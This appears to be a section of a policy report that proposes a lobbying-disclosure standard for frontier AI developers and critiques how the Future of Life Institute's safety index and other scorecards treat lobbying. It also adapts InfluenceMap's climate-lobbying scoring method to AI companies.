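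The standard also needs a fixed rule about which bills it covers, or companies will leave out the awkward ones, such as SB 3444, the liability bill that OpenAI backed in Illinois. The rule should cover every bill, regulation or draft law that would create, change or remove safety or liability duties for frontier developers. It should include proposals for federal preemption and apply in every country where the company lobbies.

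| Field | How an outsider could check it | When to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Position on each bill, with the date and bill version | Committee records, testimony, state registers that record positions | Within 7 days of telling an official |
| Amendments sought | Later versions of the bill, legislators' accounts | Within 7 days of the request |
| Text sent to officials | Public-records requests, copies from recipients | Within 30 days |
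| Associations: fee, board role, disagreements | Membership lists, tax returns naming directors, the associations' letters | Fees and roles yearly; disagreements within 7 days |
| Payments to lobbyists, think tanks and coalitions | Lobbying registers, recipients' own accounts | Quarterly |
| Political spending | Campaign finance records | Within 30 days |
| Board committee and executive responsible | Committee's terms of reference, signatures on letters | Within 30 days of a change |
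| Annual review of conflicts and action taken | A tracker's own record, an independent auditor | Yearly |

These deadlines are a proposal, and longer ones would be reasonable for a legislature that moves more slowly than California's. If a final vote is due before a deadline for the first three fields, the company should publish before the vote.

The full standard should apply only to developers above the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws, because smaller firms could reasonably object to the cost of complying. Smaller firms would publish only their positions and the text they sent, which they have already written. The work should also be manageable for a large developer. Anthropic named twelve bills in its federal report for April to June 2026, and not all of them would fall under the rule.

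### Positions, amendments and text

The first field would replace many of the "no public position" entries in a tracker. Companies should choose from a short list of labels, such as "support", "oppose unless amended" and "neutral", and explain their choice in a sentence. They should also disclose any bill they lobbied on without taking a position.

The second field covers what a company wants changed. If each developer had published its requests on SB 53, readers could have seen which developers, if any, had asked legislators to drop the independent audits. They still couldn't have proved that a developer's request caused the removal, because several groups may have asked for it.

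Companies that object to a clause should also say what they would accept instead. In Hodgson and Rembert's guide, Amy Meyer of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, distinguishes associations that oppose a bill but support another way to achieve the bill's goal from those that attack every such bill. Unilever similarly accepts that an association may oppose a climate law, but expects it to help find an alternative that would cut emissions at least as effectively. An AI company that called the audits in SB 315 premature would have to say what should check developers' safety work until auditors were ready.

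Companies are most likely to resist disclosing the text itself, and will argue that they can't negotiate in public. A developer that offers to accept audits if legislators drop a liability clause may lose the deal once its critics have read the offer. Legislators' staff may also want to try out an idea before they have to defend it. This is a good argument against publishing every email the same day, but a much weaker one against publishing after 30 days, especially as the company would publish only its own side of the correspondence.

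GRI's draft would let companies withhold confidential information if they say what they left out and why. That exemption is too generous here, because a company could mark every letter to a legislator as confidential. Under a 30-day rule, Anthropic would have had to publish its draft federal bill about a month after giving it to congressional offices. It could have attached the explanation of the text that it gave only after the leak, and the offices would have found that explanation useful too.

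Some advice to governments should stay secret. A developer may need to show officials test results suggesting that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or describe a weakness in its own security. It should be free to black out those details but should still publish the date, the bill and what it asked for, since disclosing a request to narrow the definition of a safety incident, for example, doesn't help anyone build a weapon. An independent auditor with the right security clearance could check that the developer hadn't removed anything that was merely embarrassing rather than dangerous.

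A rule that covered only documents would encourage companies to make their requests by phone or in person instead. Amodei, for example, says he called Newsom about SB 1047. A company should therefore write a short note of any specific request its staff make orally, and publish it on the same schedule as its documents. Outsiders will find these notes hard to check in the United States, but in Brussels they could compare them with the Commission's published list of meetings and, where they exist, the minutes.

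### Associations and money

For each association it belongs to, a developer should publish the annual fee it pays, the part of the fee that pays for lobbying, and any board or committee seat it holds. US members usually know how much of their fee pays for lobbying. If a company doesn't know what an association lobbied for, it can ask. Hodgson and Rembert recommend that companies get a yearly account from each association of how it spent their money and what positions it took.

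The company should also report any disagreements with its trade associations and name the bill involved. Investors told Hodgson and Rembert that they were tired of reading that a company doesn't agree with its trade associations on every issue. That statement is true of nearly every company, so it gives readers no information. OpenAI or Anthropic could have written "TechNet's testimony on the audit requirement in SB 315 does not represent our view" in a few minutes, and Illinois legislators could have used it.

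Climate policy offers models for handling a lasting disagreement with an association. The Spanish energy company Iberdrola first discusses the problem with the association, then sends a "notification of dissatisfaction", then warns that it may leave. If the association has no credible plan after 12 months, Iberdrola criticises it publicly, asks it to stop lobbying on the issue, or suspends or ends its membership. A year is too long for a dispute over an AI bill. Only 47 days passed between TechNet's testimony on SB 315 and Governor Pritzker's signature. A developer can take a year to decide whether to leave, but it needs to state its disagreement while the bill is pending.

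A developer should list its payments to lobbyists by recipient and jurisdiction. The federal register leaves out state lobbying, which made up a quarter of registered US lobbying spending in 2023, according to Perez Ludena and Ozdemir. The share may well be higher for lobbying on frontier AI safety, since states have passed all the US laws on it so far. Listing each lobbying firm separately would also help researchers avoid double counting.

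The same list should include think tanks, academic centres and coalitions, with the amount and purpose of each payment. Such a list would have let child-safety groups see that OpenAI funded the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition before lending their names to it. Companies should also include grants from their charitable foundations if the recipients work on AI policy. Hodgson and Rembert found little mention of foundations in climate lobbying reports and recommend mentioning them in at least a footnote. A grant doesn't prove that the recipient lobbied for the donor, so the company should describe it as funding unless it also asked the recipient to lobby.

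A developer should list its political spending separately from its lobbying. If Anthropic included its donation to Public First in its lobbying total, nobody could tell how much it had spent on talking to officials. Outsiders can check most donations against campaign finance records, but some political groups don't have to name their donors, so a company's own list may be the only evidence of its donations to them. The Center for Political Accountability suggests that companies require such groups to report who received the company's money and how much.

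### Board oversight and the annual review

Anthropic's draft bill, which Amodei hadn't read, also raised the question of who approves what a company sends to legislators. If Anthropic had named an executive who had to approve all legislative text, outsiders would have known whom to ask about the bill, and the executive would have had a strong reason to read it.

The board should check that the company's lobbying is consistent with its safety commitments. Few boards have done the equivalent for climate policy. Hodgson and Rembert cite research by the data firm ESGAUGE on 278 S&P 500 companies that had given a board committee responsibility for environmental issues. Only two of those committees also oversaw lobbying, and none reported overseeing climate lobbying. At an AI developer, one committee should oversee both the safety framework and the lobbying on safety laws. Because the committee's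 existence doesn't show that it ever objected to anything, the company should also publish how often the committee discussed lobbying and whether it changed any position.

In its annual review, a developer should list every request it made that would have weakened, delayed or removed a legal duty to do something it had promised. It should then say whether it changed the request, changed the promise, or kept both and why. Anthropic, for instance, would have to list the self-certified evaluators in its draft federal bill next to its commitment to third-party audits. Such a list would be more concrete than the climate reviews, in which companies repeatedly concluded that their lobbying was consistent with their commitments.

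A company can also remove a conflict by weakening its promise. Several developers have already loosened their pledges to pause. The review should compare each request with the commitments in force when the company made it, and list any commitments the company has since changed.

An independent auditor should check the review, and the people who compile a tracker should compare it with their own records, as InfluenceMap does for climate. The auditor can read unpublished letters, and the tracker may contain leaks and association letters that the company would prefer to leave out of the review.

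### A sample entry

Anthropic's lobbying on SB 315 is a useful example because a fair amount of it is already public. The right-hand column lists questions that the company is best placed to answer.

| Field | On the public record | For Anthropic to add |
|---|---|---|
| Bill | Illinois SB 315, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed 6 July 2026 | Other versions on which it lobbied |
| Position | Support, by June 2026 | When it first told a legislator, and which version it supported |
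| Amendments and text | Its requests helped to shape the May amendments, which clarified the audit rules and moved the effective date to 2028 | Which changes it asked for, its letters and suggested wording, and whether it would have supported the bill without them |
| Associations | TechNet, which it had joined, criticised the audit requirement on 20 May | Fee, any board or committee seat, and whether it objected |
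| Payments | Not covered by its federal lobbying reports | Fees to lobbyists in Illinois and payments to groups that campaigned on the bill |
| Responsibility | Chief executive: Dario Amodei | Executive who approved the position, and when the board committee discussed it |
| Conflicts | Support was consistent with its commitment to third-party audits, but its draft federal bill, published by *Politico* on 16 October, would have overridden the law | Whether it wants SB 315 to stay in force, and what preemption wording it now proposes |

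Political spending is missing from the table because it has a separate entry.

Outsiders can determine Anthropic's position on the bill without its help, but not the specific changes it wanted. Asking only for clearer audit rules is quite different from asking for an extra year, and outsiders currently can't tell which Anthropic did. The tracker's entry on the bill also has to stay open after the governor signs it, because the most serious conflict in the entry appeared more than three months later, when the draft federal bill became public.

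### If the standard became law

Companies whose lobbying records would embarrass them have the least reason to adopt a voluntary disclosure standard. A legislature could make the standard compulsory, but developers might then challenge the law as compelled speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts.

This objection is weakest for the basic facts about lobbying. In United States v. Harriss (1954), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that made lobbyists disclose their spending, though it read the law narrowly to cover only direct communication with Congress about legislation. Iowa makes lobbyists declare which side their clients are on. A law requiring disclosure of positions, dates and payments to lobbyists would resemble these rules fairly closely. Requiring disclosure of payments to think tanks would be harder to defend on the same grounds, because those payments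 involve no direct contact with legislators.

The annual review would be the part most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, since it would make a company comment on its own consistency. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how their policies dealt with subjects such as hate speech. A legislature could reduce this risk by requiring a company to disclose only what it asked for, when, and which safety framework was in force at the time. Outsiders could then compare the company's requests with its framework themselves.

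## How existing AI safety scorecards treat lobbying

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index assesses what companies do about safety laws, but it doesn't grade lobbying separately. Lobbying probably has very little effect on the grades it gives.

### One indicator out of 37

For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as Risk Assessment and Existential Safety. Lobbying is covered by one indicator, "Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations", which is one of ten in the Information Sharing domain. The other nine include whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, whether it signed the EU's Code of Practice and whether it answered the institute's own survey.

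The institute's staff collect the evidence, and a panel of seven outside experts grades it. Each reviewer gives a company one letter grade per domain, though not every reviewer grades every domain. There are no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer could base most of the grade on lobbying while another ignored it. The institute averages the reviewers' grades to get a domain score, then averages the six domain scores. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

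If reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally, lobbying would make up a tenth of the domain score and a sixtieth of the overall score. An A is worth 4 points and an F 0, so going from an F to an A on lobbying would add only about 0.07 points overall. Google DeepMind, in third place, could rise from 2.01 to 2.08 at most, still below OpenAI's 2.28. Reviewers can give lobbying more weight, but even if they all ignored the other nine indicators, it would determine only a sixth of the overall score.

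To keep the grades consistent, the institute gives reviewers a short description of each one. In this domain, every description combines disclosure, cooperation with outsiders and public messaging. These are the parts about advocacy:

| Grade | What the description says about advocacy |
|---|---|
| A | "publicly and legislatively advocates for stronger safety and accountability standards" |
| B | "publicly supports most safety initiatives while maintaining some self-interest" |
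| C | "adopts mixed or neutral positions on safety regulation" |
| D | "messaging downplays risks or discourages stronger oversight" |
| F | "messaging actively undermines safety regulation or misleads the public on risk" |

The scale compares companies with an external benchmark, while the institute's written advice to OpenAI and Google DeepMind compares them with their own commitments. A reader who sees only the letter grade can't tell how a company did by either standard.

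OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a B- for Information Sharing, but the institute writes in the same report that the two companies take a "more hostile and at times complicated stance" towards safety regulation, which seems to merit a C or a D. Reviewers presumably gave them credit for other things, such as OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. That is reasonable for a domain called Information Sharing, but it makes the B- nearly useless as evidence about lobbying.

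### What the reviewers see

Before grading, each reviewer receives a sheet of evidence on every indicator. The policy-engagement sheet is much fuller for some companies than for others:

| Company | Evidence given to reviewers in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its positions on SB 1047, SB 53, SB 315 and preemption; a $20 million political donation |
| OpenAI | Its positions on the EU AI Act, SB 1047, SB 315 and preemption; its co-founder's super PAC |
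| Google DeepMind | Its positions on the EU AI Act, SB 1047 and preemption; industry groups' opposition to SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 |
| Meta | Its positions on the EU AI Act, SB 1047 and preemption; industry groups' opposition to the RAISE Act and SB 315 |
| xAI | Elon Musk's post in favour of SB 1047 |
| Mistral | Its chief executive's remark that the EU AI Act is in a "workable state" |
| DeepSeek | Its part in drafting a voluntary Chinese security standard |
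| Alibaba Cloud | Its part in drafting a binding Chinese labelling standard |
| Z.ai | Nothing |

The sheet isn't consistent about when an association's position counts as a member's. On the RAISE Act, reviewers read that "Meta opposed" the law through affiliated groups, but that groups "with ties to Google" opposed it. The evidence for the two companies is nearly the same. An earlier sheet, the Future of Life Institute's *Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025), lists Tech:NYC and CCIA for both companies and adds only the AI Alliance for Meta. Meta's part in launching that group may justify somewhat stronger wording, but it hardly justifies saying that Meta opposed the law while Google only had ties to groups that did.

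The sheet lists TechNet's opposition to SB 53 only under Google, although Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been members of the group at some point. If an association's position counts against one member, it should count against every company that was a member at the time, or the sheet should list it separately for everyone.

**Chinese companies.** The summer 2025 sheet had no information on DeepSeek or Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai). The next one, the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), described the work on national standards by DeepSeek and the newly added Alibaba Cloud. This was sensible because Chinese firms influence policy differently from American ones, and a sheet about California bills would miss what they do. The institute explains in its reviewers' guide to Chinese regulation that even voluntary standards matter in China, because regulators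 refer to them when judging whether a company has obeyed binding rules.

But a company's name on a list of drafters shows only that it took part. DeepSeek may have argued for stricter security tests or looser ones. The institute also notes that the standard DeepSeek worked on doesn't mention frontier AI risks, while Alibaba's deals with labelling AI-generated content. Neither entry is comparable with a letter supporting or opposing SB 53, and it isn't obvious what grade either should receive.

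The institute defines policy engagement as public statements, consultation responses, testimony, membership of lobbying coalitions and work on drafting rules. The definition doesn't mention political donations, but the entries for both Anthropic and OpenAI start with them. Anthropic's lists its gift to Public First Action, which planned to back 30 to 50 candidates. OpenAI's lists Leading the Future, which Greg Brockman co-founded, and gives the super PAC's spending up to May 2026 as almost $16 million.

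Reviewers should probably know about both, but one is a company's own donation and the other is the work of an executive at OpenAI, which says it doesn't directly fund super PACs. The sheet includes that denial, but reviewers still mentioned OpenAI's connection to the group when they criticised its record on policy. Nobody outside the panel can tell whether the connection counted against OpenAI more than the company's opposition to SB 1047 did.

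The sheet shows reviewers "N/A" for Anthropic and OpenAI on the RAISE Act but "No public stance" for xAI, with no explanation of the difference. "N/A" usually means "not applicable", which would be wrong here because the law covers large developers such as these two. The sheet also treats personal statements unevenly, including Musk's post but omitting Jack Clark's criticism of the RAISE Act.

Much of the 2026 sheet repeats earlier editions, but some detail has been lost. In the summer 2025 sheet, the Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI had pushed to delay transparency requirements in the EU and to limit liability for general-purpose models. It also linked to Google's and Meta's letters on SB 1047. The later sheets omit OpenAI's requests and the links to the letters. The description of Google DeepMind's position on preemption changed from "supported" to a call for "federal leadership",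 although both descriptions are based on the same 2025 submission to the White House. A reviewer who joined the panel in 2026 would have had to look up the old edition to notice these changes.

### The panel's comments

The reviewers' written comments are more informative than the grades. In its July 2026 report, the Future of Life Institute writes that reviewers credited Anthropic with generally positive engagement. The reviewers found Google DeepMind "largely uncooperative on policy" and saw a gap between what its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, tells the public and how Google behaves politically. They described xAI as mostly silent apart from Musk's support for SB 1047.

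They criticized OpenAI most harshly for changing its positions. They said it had opposed SB 53 and later claimed to believe in "reverse federalism", but the sheet they had gave OpenAI's position on SB 53 as "No public stance". They may have read its letter to Governor Newsom as opposition, or known something the sheet left out. They also accused OpenAI of backtracking on Illinois legislation within a month. The sheet lists only its endorsement of SB 315, so they may have meant SB 3444, the liability bill.

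The reviewers' own knowledge is useful, since a panel that knew only the sheet would have missed SB 3444. But readers can't check the evidence that reviewers added, because the institute publishes only the evidence it gave them.

The panel is also not entirely neutral about legislation. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and most are academics, but one, Sneha Revanur, is the founder and president of Encode, which campaigns for AI laws. Someone in that position probably knows unusually well which companies fought a bill, but probably also wants the bill to pass. Because the individual grades are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether Revanur graded this domain or whether her doing so affected the result.

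### A survey without a question on lobbying

The institute sends companies a survey to fill gaps in the public record. The 2026 version has 34 questions: 16 on whistleblowing, six on external testing, three on the use of models inside the company, and nine on safety practices and teams. None is about lobbying. The closest is about whether a company's whistleblowing policy covers misleading statements about AI capabilities, such as statements to regulators.

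OpenAI raised the subject anyway. In the last free-text box, it listed four of its policy papers, on the economy, superintelligence, child safety and teenagers, but didn't name any bills.

The institute could easily add a survey question asking which bills a company has supported, opposed or tried to amend since the last edition, and what changes it wanted. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai all answered the 2026 survey, and the institute publishes the answers in full. If Google left the question about SB 315 blank, readers would know that it had declined to answer, which is more than they can learn from "No public stance".

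The Future of Life Institute has examined other subjects in far more detail than lobbying. For the summer 2025 edition of its index, it scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, such as whether the policy protects former employees and how soon someone must acknowledge a report. Lobbying would be harder to score this way, because companies don't publish lobbying policies that the institute's staff could read and mark. But the institute can include detailed scoring in the index when it wants to, as it did for whistleblowing.

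### How the treatment of lobbying has changed

Lobbying was more prominent in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 scorecard, where the indicator, then called "Lobbying on AI Safety Regulations", was one of five in the Governance and Accountability domain. With equal weights, it would have counted for a thirtieth of the overall score, twice its share in 2026. The panel went further and treated advocacy as "a significant factor" in that domain. It lowered the grades of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for lobbying against the EU AI Act, SB 1047 and the RAISE Act.

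Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, which had no lobbying evidence against them, both scored 1.35 in the domain, ahead of Google DeepMind with 1.0 and Meta with 0.85. Reviewers also criticised Google DeepMind and Meta over retaliation against employees who had raised concerns, so lobbying wasn't the only reason for their lower scores.

By December 2025 the Future of Life Institute had given the indicator its present name and moved it to Information Sharing. The new name also covers companies that help write good rules. The new domain is a worse fit, because the grade now mixes disclosure with alignment. The institute doesn't seem to have finished the move. In the 2026 report, its description of Governance and Accountability still mentions companies' "legislative messaging", although none of the four indicators left in that domain covers it.

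The grades since then haven't followed the policy evidence:

| Company | Information Sharing, December 2025 | Information Sharing, July 2026 | New evidence on bills in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A- | B+ | Endorsed SB 315 |
| OpenAI | B | B- | Endorsed SB 315 |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | CCIA opposed SB 315 |
| Meta | D- | D+ | CCIA opposed SB 315 |
| xAI | C | D | No public stance on SB 315 |

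The grades of both companies that endorsed SB 315 fell, and those of both companies whose association opposed it rose. These figures give little sign that supporting a safety bill improves a company's grade, but they don't mean that reviewers rewarded opposition. Survey participation is one of the ten indicators, and Meta answered the survey in 2026 after skipping the previous one, while xAI stopped answering. The panel had also lost two reviewers and gained one.

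The institute's advice has changed as well. In summer 2025 it suggested that Google DeepMind's safety team and Google's policy team coordinate better. In December it told both Google DeepMind and OpenAI to reduce their lobbying against state safety rules, and OpenAI to align its public positions with its commitments. By July 2026 only the advice to align public positions with commitments was left. That advice is easier to defend to a company that dislikes state laws on principle, but a company that has promised little would have to do less to follow it.

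The Future of Life Institute's web page for its 2026 index includes the finding about the gap between leaders' messages and their companies' stance on legislation. The two-page summary of the same edition omits that finding and doesn't mention lobbying.

### Other scorecards

Several other projects assess AI companies, and the Future of Life Institute draws on some of them. SaferAI, a research nonprofit, rates companies' published safety frameworks on how they identify, analyse, treat and govern risks, and it updated its ratings in July 2026. The ratings show how definite a company's commitments are, so they could help anyone comparing those commitments with the company's lobbying.

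AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluates what companies do to avert catastrophic risks, and the institute uses the site's record of their safety research. Stein-Perlman's second site, AISafetyClaims.org, tracks companies' safety claims. Both were last updated in September 2025, before the RAISE Act became law and the debate over SB 315 began, so neither covers the companies' most recent positions.

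Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, first published in October 2023, measures how much companies reveal about their models and is a useful precedent for a disclosure score. The OECD has also compared what companies reported about their risk management under a voluntary G7 scheme.

The institute credits outside groups with help on safety frameworks, safety research and whistleblowing, but credits none for the evidence on policy engagement. Its staff probably gathered that evidence themselves, for nine companies and several jurisdictions, while also working on 36 other indicators. A tracker devoted to lobbying could supply this evidence, as SaferAI supplies material on safety frameworks.

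### Trackers of money, bills and positions

Existing trackers cover different parts of AI lobbying, and the best-developed ones track money. For example, Bloomberg Government found that lobbying firms' AI-related earnings were 38% higher in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. But Hillier found that it is hard to draw firm conclusions about particular issues from the filings behind such figures.

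Law firms publish trackers of AI bills. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), last updated on 3 August, lists each bill's sponsors, relevant provisions and status. One of its four sections covers restrictions on developers and deployers. It has no column for companies' positions because it is meant to show what the law may soon require. It also covers only selected topics. Someone building a tracker of companies' positions could still start from a list like this and add the state bills it omits.

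*AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, deals directly with companies' policy positions and also covers Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, which the Future of Life Institute does not grade. It argues that many people have read too much support into Anthropic's letter on SB 1047. It notes that if a bill is only slightly better than nothing, the right response may be to wait for one with fewer drawbacks. This is a more careful reading of the letter than the institute's "cautious support".

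But the post is one person's assessment at one moment. It described strong regulation as "not on the table" and said that every US frontier developer opposed it to some degree. By December 2026, Congress had three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed a state law with mandatory audits. A reader who found the post then could not tell which of its judgements still held.

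The three editions of the Future of Life Institute's evidence sheets since July 2025 amount to a rough tracker, with a dated record of the same companies about every six months. But much can happen in this field between editions. The institute stopped collecting evidence for the latest edition on 3 June 2026. Two days later CCIA asked Governor Pritzker to veto SB 315, and in October *Politico* published Anthropic's draft federal bill. Reviewers saw neither document before they graded the companies.

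## How to score lobbying against safety commitments

Climate researchers already run the kind of dedicated lobbying tracker that AI policy lacks. InfluenceMap, the think tank that checks companies' climate lobbying reports, has scored companies on its LobbyMap platform since 2015. By September 2024, the platform covered about 600 companies and 300 industry associations. Most of its arithmetic would work for AI developers, but deciding what to measure them against is harder.

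### How LobbyMap scores a company

InfluenceMap's analysts collect pieces of evidence, such as consultation responses, executives' speeches and letters released under freedom of information laws. They score each piece from −2 to +2 according to how well it matches a benchmark. For evidence about a specific government proposal, the scale works like this:

| Score | What the company did |
|---|---|
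| +2 | Supported the policy strongly, or pushed to strengthen it |
| +1 | Gave it general support |
| 0 | Took no clear position |
| −1 | Was unsupportive, or supported it with major conditions that would weaken it |
| −2 | Opposed it |

This scale works well for some AI cases that are hard to classify. Anthropic's "Support if Amended" letter on SB 1047 would probably score −1, because the amendments would have weakened the bill. Anthropic's later letter to Governor Newsom might score +1. OpenAI's letter opposing the bill would score −2.

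The analysts file each item in a grid. Each row is a policy question, such as carbon taxes or renewable energy, and each column is a type of source, such as company websites or consultation responses. Within each cell, the analysts give more weight to recent items and to those they rate as more important on a scale from 0 to 10. Items more than five years old get no weight, and only those from the last three years get much.

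InfluenceMap then combines the cells, giving more weight to questions about specific policies than to general statements about climate change. Among the sources, consultation responses and statements by top managers count the most. If a cell is empty, the other cells in its row share its weight, so a missing source neither raises nor lowers the result.

The resulting organization score runs from 0 for full opposition to 100 for full support. InfluenceMap treats a score above 75 as broad support for climate policy in line with the science, and a score below 50 as misalignment, which is more serious the lower the score. Scores in between indicate a mixed record.

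InfluenceMap does not explain in its methodology how it converts an average between −2 and +2 into a score out of 100. The simplest conversion is 25 × (average + 2), which turns −2 into 0, a neutral average into 50, and +2 into 100. On an older page, InfluenceMap instead divides a company's points by the maximum possible. In its example, a company with 71 points from 93 cells gets 71 ÷ 186, or 38%. The first conversion would give the same company 69. Anyone copying the method therefore needs to publish the conversion as well as the weights.

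An AI tracker should also weight sources differently from LobbyMap, which gives statements by top managers as much prominence as consultation responses. Under that approach, Sam Altman's 2023 call for licensing could have offset much of what OpenAI was asking for in Europe. Wei, Ezell and colleagues note in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) that companies that support AI regulation in public are often much less supportive in private. Text that a company sent to officials about a particular bill should therefore count for much more than a speech.

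The rule on age is sensible, but it would quickly reduce the weight of some of the best evidence. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 evidence sheet describes how Google argued that the EU should place duties further down the value chain, on companies that use a model in their products, and how Meta sought exemptions for open-source models. Both efforts date from 2022 and 2023, so they would now count for little. OpenAI's September 2022 paper for EU officials would drop out in September 2027. This is fine for a score of current positions, as long as the tracker keeps the old entries where readers can find them.

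### Associations and how active a company is

InfluenceMap gives each trade association an organization score, using the same method as for companies. It then rates the strength of each member's relationship with the association from 1 to 10. The rating is higher if the member sits on the board or the association has few members, and lower if the member publicly disagrees with the association. A second rating, from 0 to 10, estimates the association's influence in its jurisdiction, based on the opinions of businesspeople, policymakers and civil society groups.

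A company's relationship score is a weighted average of its associations' scores:

**Relationship score = sum of (association score × strength × influence) ÷ sum of (strength × influence)**

This formula reproduces the 48% in InfluenceMap's own example of a company with six associations. It behaves oddly, though, when a company belongs to only one. Strength and influence then cancel out, and the company receives the association's full score whether it chairs the board or only pays dues. InfluenceMap can correct for this in the next step, which combines the two scores:

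**Overall score = (1 − W) × organization score + W × relationship score**

W is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the associations count. InfluenceMap calculates it from the number and strength of a company's relationships with associations and from the associations' influence, so that a small sample doesn't distort the result. InfluenceMap describes these factors but gives no formula.

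LobbyMap leaves out think tanks and lobbying consultancies because many disclose too little for consistent tracking. An AI tracker that copied this rule could miss the OpenAI-funded Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. A better rule would include any group whose funding is on record. A group with a single corporate funder should get the maximum strength of 10.

InfluenceMap also measures engagement intensity, or how actively a company lobbies on either side. A score above 12 indicates active engagement, and one above 25 indicates highly active or strategic engagement. Companies below 5 get no organization score. A similar minimum would be useful for xAI, whose record on the main frontier safety bills consists largely of one post by Elon Musk. Without a minimum, that post alone could give xAI one of the best scores in the industry.

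### No equivalent of the climate panel

InfluenceMap says it is "policy neutral" because outside authorities set its benchmarks. The main authority is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body with 195 member governments. For its 2022 report on cutting emissions, the IPCC analysed more than 1,500 scenarios and sorted them by how much warming each would probably lead to. InfluenceMap can therefore compare a company's position on gas power, for example, with the IPCC's findings on limiting warming to 1.5°C.

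InfluenceMap's other benchmark is government policy, which it uses only if the government still belongs to the Paris Agreement and its proposal does not clearly conflict with the IPCC's findings. The proposal must also be close to the government's original intent, before companies had much influence on it. If a government leaves the Paris Agreement, InfluenceMap uses the science as its benchmark instead.

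An AI tracker would have no settled benchmark for scoring lobbying. Nobody can yet calculate how much the audits in SB 315 reduce the risk of a catastrophe, or compare that with the effect of a liability rule. Governments disagree too. In December 2025, New York enacted the RAISE Act and President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, and a company can hardly be fully aligned with both.

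The condition about original intent is still worth borrowing. California legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it. If a tracker used the final law as its benchmark, a company could get a requirement like this removed, praise what was left and receive a positive score. Analysts can avoid this by scoring each request against the version of the bill the company wanted to change. But the earlier version isn't always better, so they still need a standard for judging the change.

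Experts would not easily agree on that standard. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews about AI policy and asked what regulation should achieve. They recorded 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, argue that no policy analysis can be free of value judgements. Anyone who builds a scoring system makes such judgements when deciding what to measure and how to weight it, so it is important to make them visible. Their own tool estimates how strongly an AI policy emphasises each of five goals, including safety, national security and civil rights, and lets users decide which goals matter most. A lobbying tracker can't leave as much to its users, because it has to choose a benchmark before it can produce a score. It can still publish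 the reasons for its choice and let readers change the weights.

### Three kinds of benchmark

**The company's own commitments** are the hardest benchmark for it to dismiss, because it wrote them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals published in 2026, is especially useful because it covers laws as well as the company's own conduct. It calls for the government to have the power to block or deter dangerous deployments, and for every frontier developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. It also says Congress should not override state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's framework.

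That is specific enough to test the draft bill Anthropic circulated later that year. The framework calls for governments and industry to set standards for evaluators, but the draft would have let evaluators certify themselves and barred the Commerce Department from setting standards. The draft was weaker than the framework on this point, yet it would have overridden state frontier laws. A tracker could therefore score it negatively using only Anthropic's own words. The draft's requirement to persuade a court before blocking a model is harder to score, because the framework also called for safeguards against misuse of the power to block models.

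Most developers' commitments say much less about legislation. A company can promise to test its models and oppose a law requiring such tests without contradicting itself, because it never promised to support the law. A tracker needs an explicit rule to connect the two, for example that a company should not lobby against a legal duty to do what it has promised to do. Companies may reply that a law would fix today's methods in place while the science is still changing. That is a fair objection to a law that prescribes particular tests, but a poor one to SB 53, which requires developers to follow frameworks they write themselves.

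Companies can also improve their scores by promising less. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called the retreat from pledges to pause a "moving goalpost". Analysts should score each item against the commitments in force at the time, as in the annual review that the disclosure standard requires. If the company had already weakened one of those commitments, the tracker should also show the score under the earlier version.

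**An external benchmark** applies the same standard to every company. One candidate is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists 16 original signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to assess risks before deploying a model, set thresholds for intolerable risk and publish a safety framework. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

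Because all five frontier developers signed, none of them can complain that an outsider imposed the standard. But the text doesn't mention lobbying or support for legislation, and some of its wording is loose. Signatories are to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", so a company could fight mandatory audits without clearly breaking its word. The text also doesn't cover who should pay if a model causes harm, so it can't be used to score positions on liability.

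The EU's Code of Practice is more detailed. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and one of its three chapters covers the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) already uses the Code as a benchmark, comparing companies' safety frameworks with its measures, such as the requirement to base decisions about developing and releasing a model on whether its risks are acceptable.

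The Code can still give misleading results when a company lobbies on another jurisdiction's law. In 2025, OpenAI asked California to accept a signature on the Code in place of the state's own rules, which looks harmless or even supportive if judged only by the Code. Meta should be scored against the Code even though it refused to sign and would object, because an external benchmark is supposed to cover companies that have made few promises.

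**An expert panel** can judge whether a company's objection to a bill is reasonable, which can't be determined from a list of commitments. The Future of Life Institute already uses one for its grades. But outsiders can't reproduce a panel's judgement unless each member explains it. AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman's scorecard of companies' safety practices, has a similar problem. He describes its scores and weights as largely judgment calls and writes, "I endorse the words more than the numbers" (Stein-Perlman, 2025).

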